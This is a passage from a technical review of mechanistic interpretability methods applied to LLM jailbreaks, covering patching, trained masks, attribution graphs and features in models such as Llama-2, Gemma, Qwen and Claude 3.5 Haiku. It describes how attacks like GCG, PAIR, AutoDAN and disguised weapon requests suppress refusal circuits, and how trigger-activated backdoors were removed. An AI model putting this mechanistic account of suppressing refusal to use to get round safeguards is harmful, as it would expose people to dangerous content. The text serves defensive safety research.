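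The choice of measure can make the method fail completely. Some studies use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched model's output and the original. That divergence is zero before any patching and can't go lower, so its slope is also zero and every component gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this problem by using task-specific measures, and the first-token gap would also avoid it for refusal.

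Even with a suitable measure, edge attribution patching can be a poor approximation of real patching. Syed and colleagues compared the two on a small model that completes code documentation and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). Edge attribution patching still recovered published circuits better on two of three tasks than ACDC, a slower method that patches edges one at a time. Its rough scores may be good enough for a shortlist, although the published circuits are imperfect standards.

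Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of attribution patching's error to how later layers respond to a change, and little to the patched component itself. They estimate the missing second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, with one more backward pass, then divide its size by that of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th in real patching but 27th in attribution patching, and its score of 1.32 marked it as suspect.

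Adding the second-order term helped unevenly. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error for the five most important components from 19.8% to 8.4% when predicting names, but only from 53.2% to 50.5% when recalling facts. On a smaller model, it more than doubled the error in the name task until Zhang and Wang split the change into five steps. In their main tests, they replaced one token or swapped names. A jailbreak changes much more of the prompt, so δ will probably be larger and the estimates worse. It is therefore important to use attribution patching to choose candidates and then confirm the highest-ranked ones with real patching, as Kramár and colleagues advise.

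### Subnetwork probing

Subnetwork probing treats the search for a circuit as a training problem. It puts a switch on every edge, with a setting m between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and adjusts the switches without changing the model's weights:

1. Start with the edges switched on.
2. Run the masked model on a batch of prompts and compare its output with the target.
3. Use the gradient to adjust all the switches at once.
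4. Repeat until the loss settles, then keep the edges whose switches stay on.

loss = (difference from the target output) + λ × (number of edges kept)

The penalty λ sets the balance between accuracy and size. Training on N examples for E rounds takes N × E forward and backward passes, counting each example separately. This is usually far more than attribution patching needs, but training adjusts the switches together, so the method can find edges that matter only in combination.

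The mask's errors come from its training objective. Changing λ or the starting point can change the circuit, and switches that worked at intermediate settings may stop working when forced fully on or off. The target matters most, because a mask trained to reproduce the word "Sure" will find edges that help produce "Sure", whether or not they have anything to do with a jailbreak.

### A jailbreak circuit in Llama-2-7B-chat

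In the workshop paper *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) applied edge attribution patching and subnetwork probing to Llama-2-7B-chat. They appended adversarial suffixes to harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. One set of prompts concerned hacking and theft, and the other covered harmful requests more generally. They used 100 prompts to find circuits and 50 to test them. The target was the agreeable opening of the reply.

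The model's graph had 1,592,881 edges. Circuits with fewer than 10% of these edges reproduced the jailbroken behaviour poorly when found by edge attribution patching, but well when found by subnetwork probing. The comparison is approximate because the published curves use a different loss for each method. Mehrbod and colleagues also used zero as the replacement value in edge attribution patching, which makes δ as large as the activation and may have contributed to the method's poor result.

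They then removed a circuit containing 5% of the edges, or about 80,000, by setting them to zero. The model without the circuit produced only the first token of each reply, and the original model wrote the rest. As a control, they started other replies with a random token. The share of replies that refused was:

| Source of the first token | Hacking and theft | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
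| Random token | 28% | 30% |
| Model without the circuit, trained on one answer token | 36% | 54% |
| Model without the circuit, trained on three answer tokens | 48% | 80% |

According to the paper's abstract, removing the circuit can reduce attack success by up to 80%. The only matching figure in the results is the 80% refusal rate in the last row, the best of four results. Because it measures refusal, not harmful compliance, it equals an 80-point fall in attack success only if every test prompt had worked before the removal and every reply that didn't refuse was harmful. A random first token alone produced 30% refusal, presumably because it stopped the reply from opening with "Sure". Compared with that control, removing the better circuit raised refusal by 50 points on general harmful requests (25 of 50 prompts) and 20 points on hacking and theft (10 of 50).

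A stronger control would have removed the same number of randomly chosen edges. When the model generated whole replies without the circuit, the text was nonsense, and even short samples often repeated the same words. Some of the rise in refusal could therefore come from general damage that made "Sure" less likely. The experiment suggests that the removed edges together opposed refusal on these prompts. It doesn't show that the jailbreak recruited them, since Mehrbod and colleagues didn't measure the same edges on the plain requests.

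Mehrbod and colleagues drew a much smaller circuit, with 0.05% of the edges (about 800), to see what the important components respond to. They ranked each attention head and MLP layer by the total strength of its edges and listed the two tokens that activated it most. For the highest-ranked components, these tokens came from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request and the suffix. They see this as support for Wei and colleagues' hypothesis that jailbreaks set a model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. The evidence is weak, because components that combine information from the whole prompt might show the same pattern on a harmless request.

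The title also presents the circuit as a way to detect jailbreaks. A detector could compare the model's first token with and without the circuit, and flag prompts where removing the circuit changes "Sure" to a refusal. But the model may also begin helpful answers to harmless requests with "Sure". Mehrbod and colleagues report no tests on benign prompts, so the false alarm rate of such a detector is unknown.

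### Newer ways to learn a circuit

Later methods also train a mask, but they change what it covers and how it learns. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier searches for safety components took a lot of computation, were unreliable, and tended to find isolated heads or neurons instead of complete circuits. Their masks can cover any combination of heads, neurons, layers and single weights. Each mask entry is fully on or off whenever the model runs, even during training, so the circuit they train is the same as the one they test. They compute gradients through a smooth version of each entry. They trained each mask on 100 examples for 100 rounds.

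Yu and colleagues' clearest results concern backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger made the model produce harmful content. Removing 0.13% of the neurons reduced the trigger's success rate from 90.6% to 5.5%, while the model's score on a maths test fell only from 72.6% to 70.9%. They also report that ordinary safety behaviour depends on a small share of heads and neurons.

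They didn't look for the circuit behind a jailbreak prompt, which may be harder to find. The backdoors came from brief extra training, so the neurons responsible could be unusually easy to separate from the rest. A jailbreak has to work through components the model already uses for other things.

In one comparison, they trained a mask without the on-or-off switches. Removing the resulting circuit reduced both a backdoor's success and the maths score to 0%, because the model had stopped working. Researchers who remove a circuit could mistake this failure for a repair if they measured only the backdoor's success.

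Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, remove the need to design a contrasting prompt. They mix each component's output h with random noise ε that has the same mean and spread as the component's normal activity:

new output = λh + (1 − λ)ε

Each component has a trained setting, λ. Training lowers λ wherever the model can tolerate noise, and the components that keep a high λ form the circuit. Bian and colleagues tested the method mainly on simple language tasks in GPT-2, not on refusal. Because the method uses no contrasting prompt, applying it to a jailbreak would find everything the model needs to produce its answer, including what it would also have used on the plain request. A second comparison would still be necessary to find what the jailbreak changed.

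## Tracing the features involved

Patching can show that an attention head or MLP layer lowered refusal, but not what the component was responding to. A head that lowers refusal under a role-play jailbreak could be responding to the persona, the tone or the requested format. Learned features can help separate these possibilities, and an attribution graph connects the features into a circuit for one prompt.

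### From neurons to features

The usual explanation for neurons with several unrelated meanings is superposition. A layer with d neurons has only d perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A model that needs more concepts than it has neurons can give each concept one of these directions, spread over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. The concepts interfere with each other, but usually only slightly, because any one text contains few of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Anthropic's method, notes that attention heads and whole layers, which are larger than neurons, also play many unrelated roles across different texts.

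A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to undo this mixing. It turns an activation h into a much longer list z, then rebuilds h from it:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each remaining entry is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while penalising active features. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance, so they label each feature after training, mainly by reading the texts that activate it most.

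A sparse autoencoder describes what a model's state contains, but not how a layer computed it. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. Its features can therefore replace the layer's neurons, which makes it possible to calculate how strongly one feature affects another.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graph, because one feature can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers, but it can also hide a chain that exists in the original model. Training takes a lot of compute, an estimated 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

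### Building an attribution graph

The method begins by replacing every MLP layer with transcoder features. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add back the reconstruction error at every layer and token. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from earlier ones, and the scaling factors that keep the residual stream at a stable size. The resulting local replacement model matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt, but it may respond differently to an experimenter's changes.

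With those values frozen, the direct influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the activation of the source. The weight w measures how well the direction that s writes matches the direction that t reads, summed over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Here is an invented example for a feature that responds to harmful requests and becomes active above 5:

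| Source | Activation | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon topic | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Request for instructions | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fictional setting | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Error node | – | – | 1 |
| Total | | | 8 |

The error node carries the part of the model's activity that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret it, so any trace that reaches it stops there.

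Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge, then scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. To find a node's influence on the output, they multiply the edges along each path between the two and add up the products. In the example, the weapon feature supplies 6 of the 12 points of absolute input to the harmful-request feature, so that edge is scaled to 0.5. If the harmful-request feature supplies 0.4 of the input to the word "I", the weapon feature's influence along that path is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

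They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. Other papers choose different thresholds. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 95% for edges, while *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops every edge below a fixed size. The node threshold can greatly affect the graph's size. Raising it from 80% to 95% on one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts increased the graph from 55 nodes to 236.

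Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking their absolute values. In the example, this would remove the fictional setting's influence, and a search for anti-refusal components needs to keep edges of that kind.

Researchers then group features that serve the same function on the prompt into supernodes, usually by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work. Interpreting a graph takes much longer than computing it, which is quick once the transcoders exist. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports computing times from seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one, counting only the 7,500 most influential features.

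The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it on that model. A common test is to set a supernode's activations to the negative of their original values and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first on the second. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse in later layers.

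Some of the agreement between the graph and the intervention results is automatic. The usual intervention fixes the model's MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer have to respond as the graph predicts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) therefore gives most weight to changes in the text the model writes.

### A partly successful jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku

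Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features to trace a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The prompt disguised the name of a weapon as a word puzzle and included a request for instructions. The model solved the puzzle, began to give dangerous information, and refused in the next sentence.

When the request was worded plainly, features for the weapon, together with the word "make", activated features for making that weapon. Those features activated others for dangerous requests, which then activated features for harmful requests and refusal in general. These general features made the model more likely to output "I", the usual first word of its refusals.

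Under the jailbreak, the model wrote the weapon's name without first representing it as a concept. Separate groups of features each extracted one part of the puzzle and promoted part of the name, and nothing in the graph combined these parts before the word appeared. The harmful-request features therefore had no representation of the weapon to respond to. The model also had about a 10% chance of misspelling the word, which fits this account.

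Recognition remained weak even after the weapon's name was in the text. Two features related to harm or refusal responded to the name at only about 30% and 10% of their peak on the plain request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that attention had failed to connect the weapon with the request for instructions. To test this, they took a feature that represents making the weapon and strongly activated it at the name's token. Harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the weapon never made refusal the most likely response. This suggests that the missing signal was the combination of topic and request.

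The model then restated the request in its own words, which brought the features for making the weapon back to about 80% of their level on the plain request. It still didn't stop, because grammar and consistency with the text already written outweighed refusal. The chance of switching to "I" at that point was only about 5%, and once the model had started listing ingredients, it was very likely to continue to the end of the clause or sentence.

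At the start of the next sentence, harmful-request features and features that respond to new sentences together promoted "However", which began the refusal. Another group of refusal features opposed "However" and promoted a direct refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues switched off the new-sentence features and kept attention frozen, the model mostly refused directly. When they let attention change, it kept complying. The new-sentence features therefore seem to enable refusal largely by changing where the model attends, a change the graph doesn't include.

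This jailbreak combines two of the accounts described earlier. The model first failed to recognise the harm, and once it did, other components outweighed refusal. Measurements at the end of the prompt would have caught the first failure but missed the later competition, which depended on words the model had already written. It is less clear whether the jailbreak recruited the sentence-continuation features. They worked against refusal, but the plain request never led to a half-finished harmful sentence, so there is no matching position for comparison.

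Lindsey and colleagues also chose this case from among their successes. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A failed jailbreak with a different reason for refusal

Chen and Lindsey described a related prompt in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), an informal note. It disguised the weapon's name more simply, and the model refused. They had expected the prompt to fall between the plain request and the successful jailbreak.

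The graph showed a familiar pattern, in which the model assembled the name, features for the weapon activated harmful-request features, and those promoted "I". However, Chen and Lindsey found no features specific to making the weapon, even though these had been central to the other refusals. If the model wasn't responding to the request to make the weapon, replacing the verb with a harmless one shouldn't matter. When they tried this, the model still refused and wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create a weapon. With the same harmless verb in the successful jailbreak, it answered helpfully. Further tests suggested that the failed disguise made the model refuse more often than a plain question did.

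Chen and Lindsey found this difference using the graph, but the graph didn't explain it. One weapon feature promoted several harmful-request features, but it was even more active on a harmless question that the model answered, so it alone couldn't account for the refusal. The remaining paths from the early harmful-request features led mostly to error nodes. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the disguise resembled jailbreaks the model had learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature to support this.

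Error nodes may be a particular problem for jailbreaks, because a transcoder reconstructs unusual text poorly. A graph may therefore be least informative for attacks that use the most unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a request for malicious code used scrambled spelling. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, so they couldn't trace the cause of the refusal.

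Feature labels can also be wrong. One feature's example texts, which came from too narrow a dataset, suggested that it responded to making the weapon, but Chen and Lindsey found that usernames and emoji related to the word activated it about as strongly. A researcher who trusted a label based on those examples would have thought the graph confirmed the usual reason for refusing.

### Separating harm features from refusal features

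Lindsey and colleagues also looked at connections that hold across many prompts and found that features for particular kinds of harm feed into features for harmful requests in general, which connect to refusal features. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text, without chat data, contained very few refusal features. This suggests that a model learns about kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that later training connects them to refusal.

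In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a similar link in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, they took the 10 features whose directions were closest to the refusal direction. They then kept the 20 with the greatest effect on refusal, as estimated by a form of attribution patching.

To separate the two types, they repeated the search for seven categories of harm. They called a feature a refusal feature if it appeared in every category's set, which gave 7 for Gemma and 10 for Llama, and treated the rest as harm features. Driving the harm features to negative values reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while much larger random sets of features reduced it by 5% and 19%. The harm features therefore seem to act upstream of the refusal features.

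Yeo and colleagues then took harmful requests that WildJailbreak, a public dataset, disguises as innocent ones. They had another model rewrite each in explicit terms, and kept only the pairs in which the explicit version led to a refusal. The table shows how much less active each group of features was on the disguised version:

| Features | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, refusal | 73% | 18% |
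| Gemma, harm | 49% | 30% |
| Llama, refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, harm | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, successful attacks greatly reduced the refusal features but left the harm features nearly unchanged, as the suppression account predicts. In Gemma, both sets of features fell, so weaker recognition of harm may have contributed. The failed attacks show that disguising a request doesn't by itself greatly reduce the refusal features.

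Yeo and colleagues also tested suffixes that add framing words to an unchanged harmful request. The suffixes reduced the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single word caused most of the reduction, and suppressing the harm features then had much less additional effect. The word may have interrupted the same route from harm features to refusal features.

The selection method limits what these results can show. A feature that recognises harm of every kind would appear in all seven sets, so Yeo and colleagues would count it as a refusal feature. The search also started with features that point toward refusal, as with the heads that Arditi and colleagues chose, so the results are evidence of suppression but can't rule out recruitment.

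Yeo and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with Agarwal's finding that refusal features became more active under a role-play jailbreak of the same small Gemma model. The difference between the attacks might matter. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) distinguishes wrapper attacks, which put the original request inside a template, from attacks that rewrite it. Agarwal used a wrapper, so the explicit request was still there for refusal features to detect, whereas Yeo and colleagues disguised requests by rewording them. The measures also differ, since Agarwal added up the influence of many features. Her total could rise even if the few features that Yeo and colleagues tracked became less active.

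### What a graph of active features leaves out

Yeo and colleagues could detect suppression because they measured the same features on both versions of a request. An attribution graph of the jailbreak alone would usually miss it, because the graph includes only active features. Suppose that a jailbreak adds a story to the invented example above, raising the fictional-setting feature's activation from 1 to 4:

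| Source | Plain request | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon topic | 6 | 6 |
| Request for instructions | 3 | 3 |
| Fictional setting | −2 | −8 |
| Error node | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 |
| Active (above 5)? | Yes | No |

The harmful-request feature is now inactive, so it disappears from the graph along with every edge into it, including the influence of −8 from the fictional-setting feature that stopped the refusal. The fictional-setting feature may still appear if it affects the output in other ways. The graph therefore shows the features that the jailbreak activated but not the ones it suppressed.

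The example also shows how recruitment can cause suppression. The fictional-setting feature doesn't have to write along the refusal direction, so the researcher can identify it as a recruited anti-refusal component only by measuring the effect of removing it.

Ameisen and colleagues ran into the same problem when studying why a model invents facts. Features for a familiar name had suppressed the features that normally make the model say it can't answer. They found the suppressed features by comparing prompts with known and unknown names and including any feature active on either kind. A researcher can add such features to a graph by hand, but must first guess which of the millions of inactive features matter.

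A feature that disappears under a jailbreak isn't necessarily a safety feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares attribution graphs with and without an attack and reports that suppression of safety features doesn't predict whether the attack succeeds. In one attack that the model refused, the features that disappeared seemed to be about cooking, the prompt's ordinary subject.

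### Counterfactual activation potential

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, a preprint by Swain and Dutta from October 2026, proposes a way to find the silenced features that matter. It distinguishes features that are inactive because nothing in the prompt drives them from those that other features hold down. Each feature f gets a score called its counterfactual activation potential (CAP):

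CAP(f) = z_α(f) × z_γ(f) × SC(f)

- α, encoder alignment, is how well the residual stream matches the direction that f reads.
- γ, suppression strength, is the total size of the negative influences on f from active features.
- SC, safety criticality, is the share of refused prompts that the model answers harmfully when an experimenter silences f.

Swain and Dutta average α and γ over the refused prompts, then convert each average to a z value, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the mean for the features they compare. In the invented example, the jailbreak raises γ from 2 to 8.

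Testing every feature would take too long, so the method first selects features that are more active on refused prompts than on benign ones. A candidate must be active on at least 10 refused prompts, and its total activity on refused prompts must be at least 1.5 times that on benign ones. The method then ranks the remaining features by how consistent the difference is and keeps the top 50. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced 35,831 features to 50 in under a minute. Because candidates must be active on refused prompts, the method can find a feature that a jailbreak turns off, but not one that is also inactive on nearly all refused prompts.

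They applied the method to five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, using about 86,000 prompts for each. For three chat models, they used PAIR to reword refused requests until the model complied, then compared the same features on both versions. Their results for 10 features per model give the following totals:

| | Activation fell | Activation rose |
|---|---|---|
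| Suppression rose | 19 | 2 |
| Suppression fell | 1 | 8 |

In the largest case, on Qwen3-1.7B, suppression quadrupled and the feature's activation fell from 59.6 to 11.9.

To test whether suppression causes the fall, Swain and Dutta left the prompt unchanged and multiplied the activations of a feature's suppressors by eight. The feature's activation fell by 42% on average, compared with 6% when they did the same to random active features in the same layers. Silencing the candidate features or amplifying their suppressors also weakened refusal. These results support the idea that one feature can weaken refusal by suppressing another.

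The score itself is harder to interpret. The residual stream contains the output of earlier suppressors, so α measures what is left after suppression. In the invented example, α would fall from 8 to 2 solely because γ rose. Even when activation falls as suppression strengthens, positive input may also have fallen.

Another problem is that two negative z values give a positive product, so a feature with below-average alignment and below-average suppression can score highly. Six of the ten highest-scoring features on Gemma-3-4B-IT were below average on both measures, including the three that lost the most activation in the PAIR comparison. The published comparison for that model also leaves out its four highest-scoring features. The measurements of individual features are therefore stronger evidence than the ranking.

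The pattern was also weaker in Gemma-2-2B, which Swain and Dutta tested in a version without chat training. Suppression rose at least threefold for all ten features, but only three became less active on the prompt. Swain and Dutta suggest that some of the other seven act only while the model is writing its reply, and that some respond to the longer, more elaborate prompts that PAIR produces.

On Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring features tended to write away from the refusal direction, even though silencing them weakened refusal. Judged by their direct contributions, they would look like anti-refusal components, so a search for features that point toward refusal, like the first step of Yeo and colleagues' method, could miss them. Swain and Dutta found that the jailbreaks had suppressed only one of the top five features in a similar ranking, compared with four of the top five in their own ranking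 by CAP. This comparison covered only ten features.

On Gemma-2-2B, returning one suppressed feature to its level on the original request restored refusal in only 27 of 182 jailbreaks (14.8%). Weakening a feature's suppressors raised its activation but also rarely restored refusal. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features together, and suggest that defences should act on sets of them. Their paired comparisons used only PAIR, so other attacks may suppress different features.

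## Sorting the circuit into subcircuits

Patching, trained masks and attribution graphs each identify components that affect a jailbroken reply. Some of these components may support refusal while others oppose it, and a developer who wants to repair the model needs to know which belong together. Researchers have grouped components by whether they help or hinder refusal, how they respond to an attack, the stage of the computation at which they act, and the prompts on which the model uses them. Chowdhury and colleagues also separated effects by the part of the prompt they come from (see the worked case of role-play jailbreaks). These groupings can divide the same components differently, since a head that opposes refusal may act early or late, and on only some prompts.

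### By sign of effect

The most direct way to sort a component is to remove it from a jailbroken run and see whether the attack succeeds more often or less. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* did this with an attack that moves an agreeable opening phrase from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's own reply. The refused and the successful versions of each prompt contain the same words in the same order, so differences in length or vocabulary can't explain the results. The researchers sorted the attention heads of Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four steps:

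1. Run both versions of each request, exchange one head's output at a time between the two runs, and score how far the next-token probabilities move.
2. Keep the ten heads with the highest scores.
3. Set each of these heads to zero in the jailbroken run and measure attack success, the share of replies that GPT-4 judges harmful.
4. If attack success rises, call the head a safety head. If it falls, call it a continuation head.

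Zeroing safety heads raised attack success on all three test sets. Zeroing continuation heads lowered it, as these results for Llama-2 show:

| Test set | No heads removed | Three continuation heads removed | Three random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

The same model therefore contains some heads that oppose refusal and others that support it, and both kinds affect the same jailbreak. The continuation heads account for only part of the attack, since at least 70% of the attack's successes remained after the researchers removed three of them.

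A head that opposes refusal under the jailbreak may oppose it just as strongly on the refused version, in which case the jailbreak didn't cause that opposition. Combining the patching in step 1 with the removal in step 3, as described earlier, could show whether it did.

Unfortunately, the paper's account of step 1 is inconsistent. It describes copying a head's jailbroken output into the refusing run, with this score, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

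score = D(refusing run, jailbroken run) − D(refusing run, patched run)

The paper interprets a high score as a sign that the patch restored refusal, but a run that already refuses has no refusal to restore. A head with no effect would leave the last term at zero and get a very high score. In the reported results, most heads score close to zero, which makes more sense if the researchers copied outputs from the refusing run into the jailbroken one. If they did, the continuation heads are some of the better evidence for recruitment, although measuring each head's contribution on both versions would be more convincing.

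The sign of a head's effect also doesn't show what the head does. The researchers weakened or strengthened the safety heads in both models and asked each model whether requests were harmful. Llama-2 recognised 89.0% of harmful requests with its safety heads unchanged, 51.5% with them removed and 96.2% with them strengthened fivefold. Qwen2.5 recognised 97.1% with or without its safety heads, but only 44.6% with them strengthened fivefold. The researchers conclude that Llama-2's safety heads mainly recognise harm and Qwen2.5's mainly produce refusals. The fall in Qwen2.5 could also reflect damage from such a large change, but heads with the same label still seem to do different jobs in the two models.

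To repair the models, the researchers set the two groups of heads against each other. At each token they run the model three times: unchanged, with the safety heads strengthened, and with the continuation heads strengthened. They then combine the logits, using a constant α to set the strength of the correction:

new logits = unchanged + α × (safety heads strengthened − continuation heads strengthened)

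In Qwen2.5, this cut attack success from 36% to 9% on JailbreakBench and from 68% to 7% on MaliciousInstruct. The same procedure with random heads left it at 30% and 67%. The correction also lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 72.5% to 61.6%. Training a copy of the model to imitate the corrected one recovered nearly all of that loss and removed the need for three runs. Attack success in the copy was 8% and 5%. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers chose α by its results on the same two test sets and generated only 32 tokens of each reply, which could miss a model that declines first and complies later.

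Strengthening safety heads can make a jailbreak less effective without showing why it worked. In Llama-2, strengthening three safety heads fivefold cut attack success on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 16%, a much larger change than removing the continuation heads produced. But the jailbreak could have worked by suppressing safety heads or by recruiting continuation heads, and strengthening the safety heads could counteract either one.

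### Affirmative and refusing components under seven attacks

He and colleagues sorted components by what they write. Their framework, JailbreakScope, which had an earlier version called JailbreakLens, gives each attention head and MLP layer a score:

score = push toward a refusing token − push toward an agreeing token

For Llama-2-7B, the tokens are "Sorry" and "Sure". He et al. look for refusing components on plain harmful requests and for affirmative components on harmless requests. In each case, they rank the components by score and cut the list at the widest gap between neighbouring scores. Among the model's attention heads, this left one refusing head and one affirmative head, both in later layers.

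They then measured the two heads under seven attacks. In the table, 1 is the affirmative head's average level on harmless requests, or the refusing head's average level on plain harmful ones:

| Prompt | Affirmative head | Refusing head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG (odd-character suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (rewording by another model) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (rule-based rewriting) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
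| CodeChameleon (rule-based disguise) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| GPTFuzz (evolved prompts) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 0.02 | 0.76 |

He and colleagues conclude that every attack suppresses refusing components and amplifies affirmative ones, but their figures for this model are less uniform. GCG and PAIR raised the affirmative head and left the refusing head unchanged, while GPTFuzz and AutoDAN weakened the refusing head and barely changed the affirmative one. Only the other three attacks clearly did both. Across all five models, the affirmative heads rose in all 35 combinations of model and attack. The refusing heads stayed within 2% of their normal level in eight of these and fell by at least 8% in the rest.

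This is the broadest evidence for recruitment, but it consists of direct contributions, which don't show what would happen without the affirmative heads. He and colleagues chose these heads because they are active when the model answers harmless requests. They might therefore become active under any successful jailbreak because earlier components have already made the model more likely to answer. The two columns also have different scales, so a rise of 1 in the affirmative head doesn't necessarily offset a fall of 1 in the refusing head.

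He and colleagues also report correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between the shift in these components and the drift of the model's internal state toward "safe". These correlations can't show whether the rise in affirmative components or the fall in refusing ones matters more, because they combine both changes into a single number before calculating the correlation.

The balance can also change during a reply. In one AutoDAN example, the refusing head was strongly active at first, and the model began by declining. The head's activity then faded, and the model went on to answer. As with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a measurement at the end of the prompt would have missed this change.

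### By response to an attack

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (ICML 2026) groups heads in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct by how their refusal signal changes under a jailbreak. The refusal direction is clearest in the middle layers (14 and 12, respectively), so the researchers needed a way to score earlier heads that feed into it.

They used a property of matrix multiplication. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the amount of the output that lies along r is the same as the amount of the input that lies along Wᵀr, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged:

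r · (Wx) = (Wᵀr) · x

For example, let W have rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), with r = (1, 1) and x = (1, 2). Then Wx is (2, 3), and its dot product with r is 5. Wᵀr is (3, 1), and its dot product with x is also 5. The researchers apply this to the matrices that determine what each head copies, which gives the direction in a head's input that would become refusal in its output. They add up these directions over all the heads in a layer to get the direction to look for one layer earlier, and repeat this down to the first layer. A head's score is the dot product of its output at the last template token with the direction projected back to that head.

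The projection leaves out MLP layers and normalisation, as the paper acknowledges. As printed, the procedure also passes the direction back only through attention heads. It omits the direct route through the residual stream, which can carry an early head's output unchanged to the middle layers. An early head's score therefore covers only part of its possible influence.

The researchers kept pairs in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the jailbroken one. About 10,000 attack samples, from methods including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and prompts that contain many examples of compliance, yielded 378 usable pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. For each head, they then compared the distributions of its scores on different kinds of prompt using the overlap coefficient:

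overlap = ∫ min(p₁(s), p₂(s)) ds

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two distributions of the score s. Identical distributions have an overlap of 1, and completely separate ones have an overlap of 0. With scores sorted into three bins, an invented head might look like this:

| Prompts | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Jailbroken | 60% | 30% | 10% |
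| Smaller of the two | 10% | 20% | 10% |

The bottom row adds up to an overlap of 0.4. The method uses a threshold of 0.5 twice:

1. Compare plain harmful requests with benign ones, and keep the head only if the overlap is below 0.5.
2. Compare plain harmful requests with jailbroken ones. If the overlap is above 0.5, the head is stable.
3. If it is below 0.5, check the averages. A head whose average score fell under attack is "adversarially compromised", and one whose score rose is "safety-aligned".

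| Model | Heads analysed | Stable | Compromised | Safety-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |

More than 60% of the compromised heads were in the first four layers, while most of the safety-aligned heads were in layers 5 to 12. The size of each group depends heavily on the threshold. The researchers call the classification stable for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, but over that range the number of compromised heads rises from 7 to 45 in Llama-3 and from 8 to 40 in Llama-2. The ranking of heads by overlap changed little when the researchers varied how much they smoothed the distributions, so it is probably more reliable than fixed groups.

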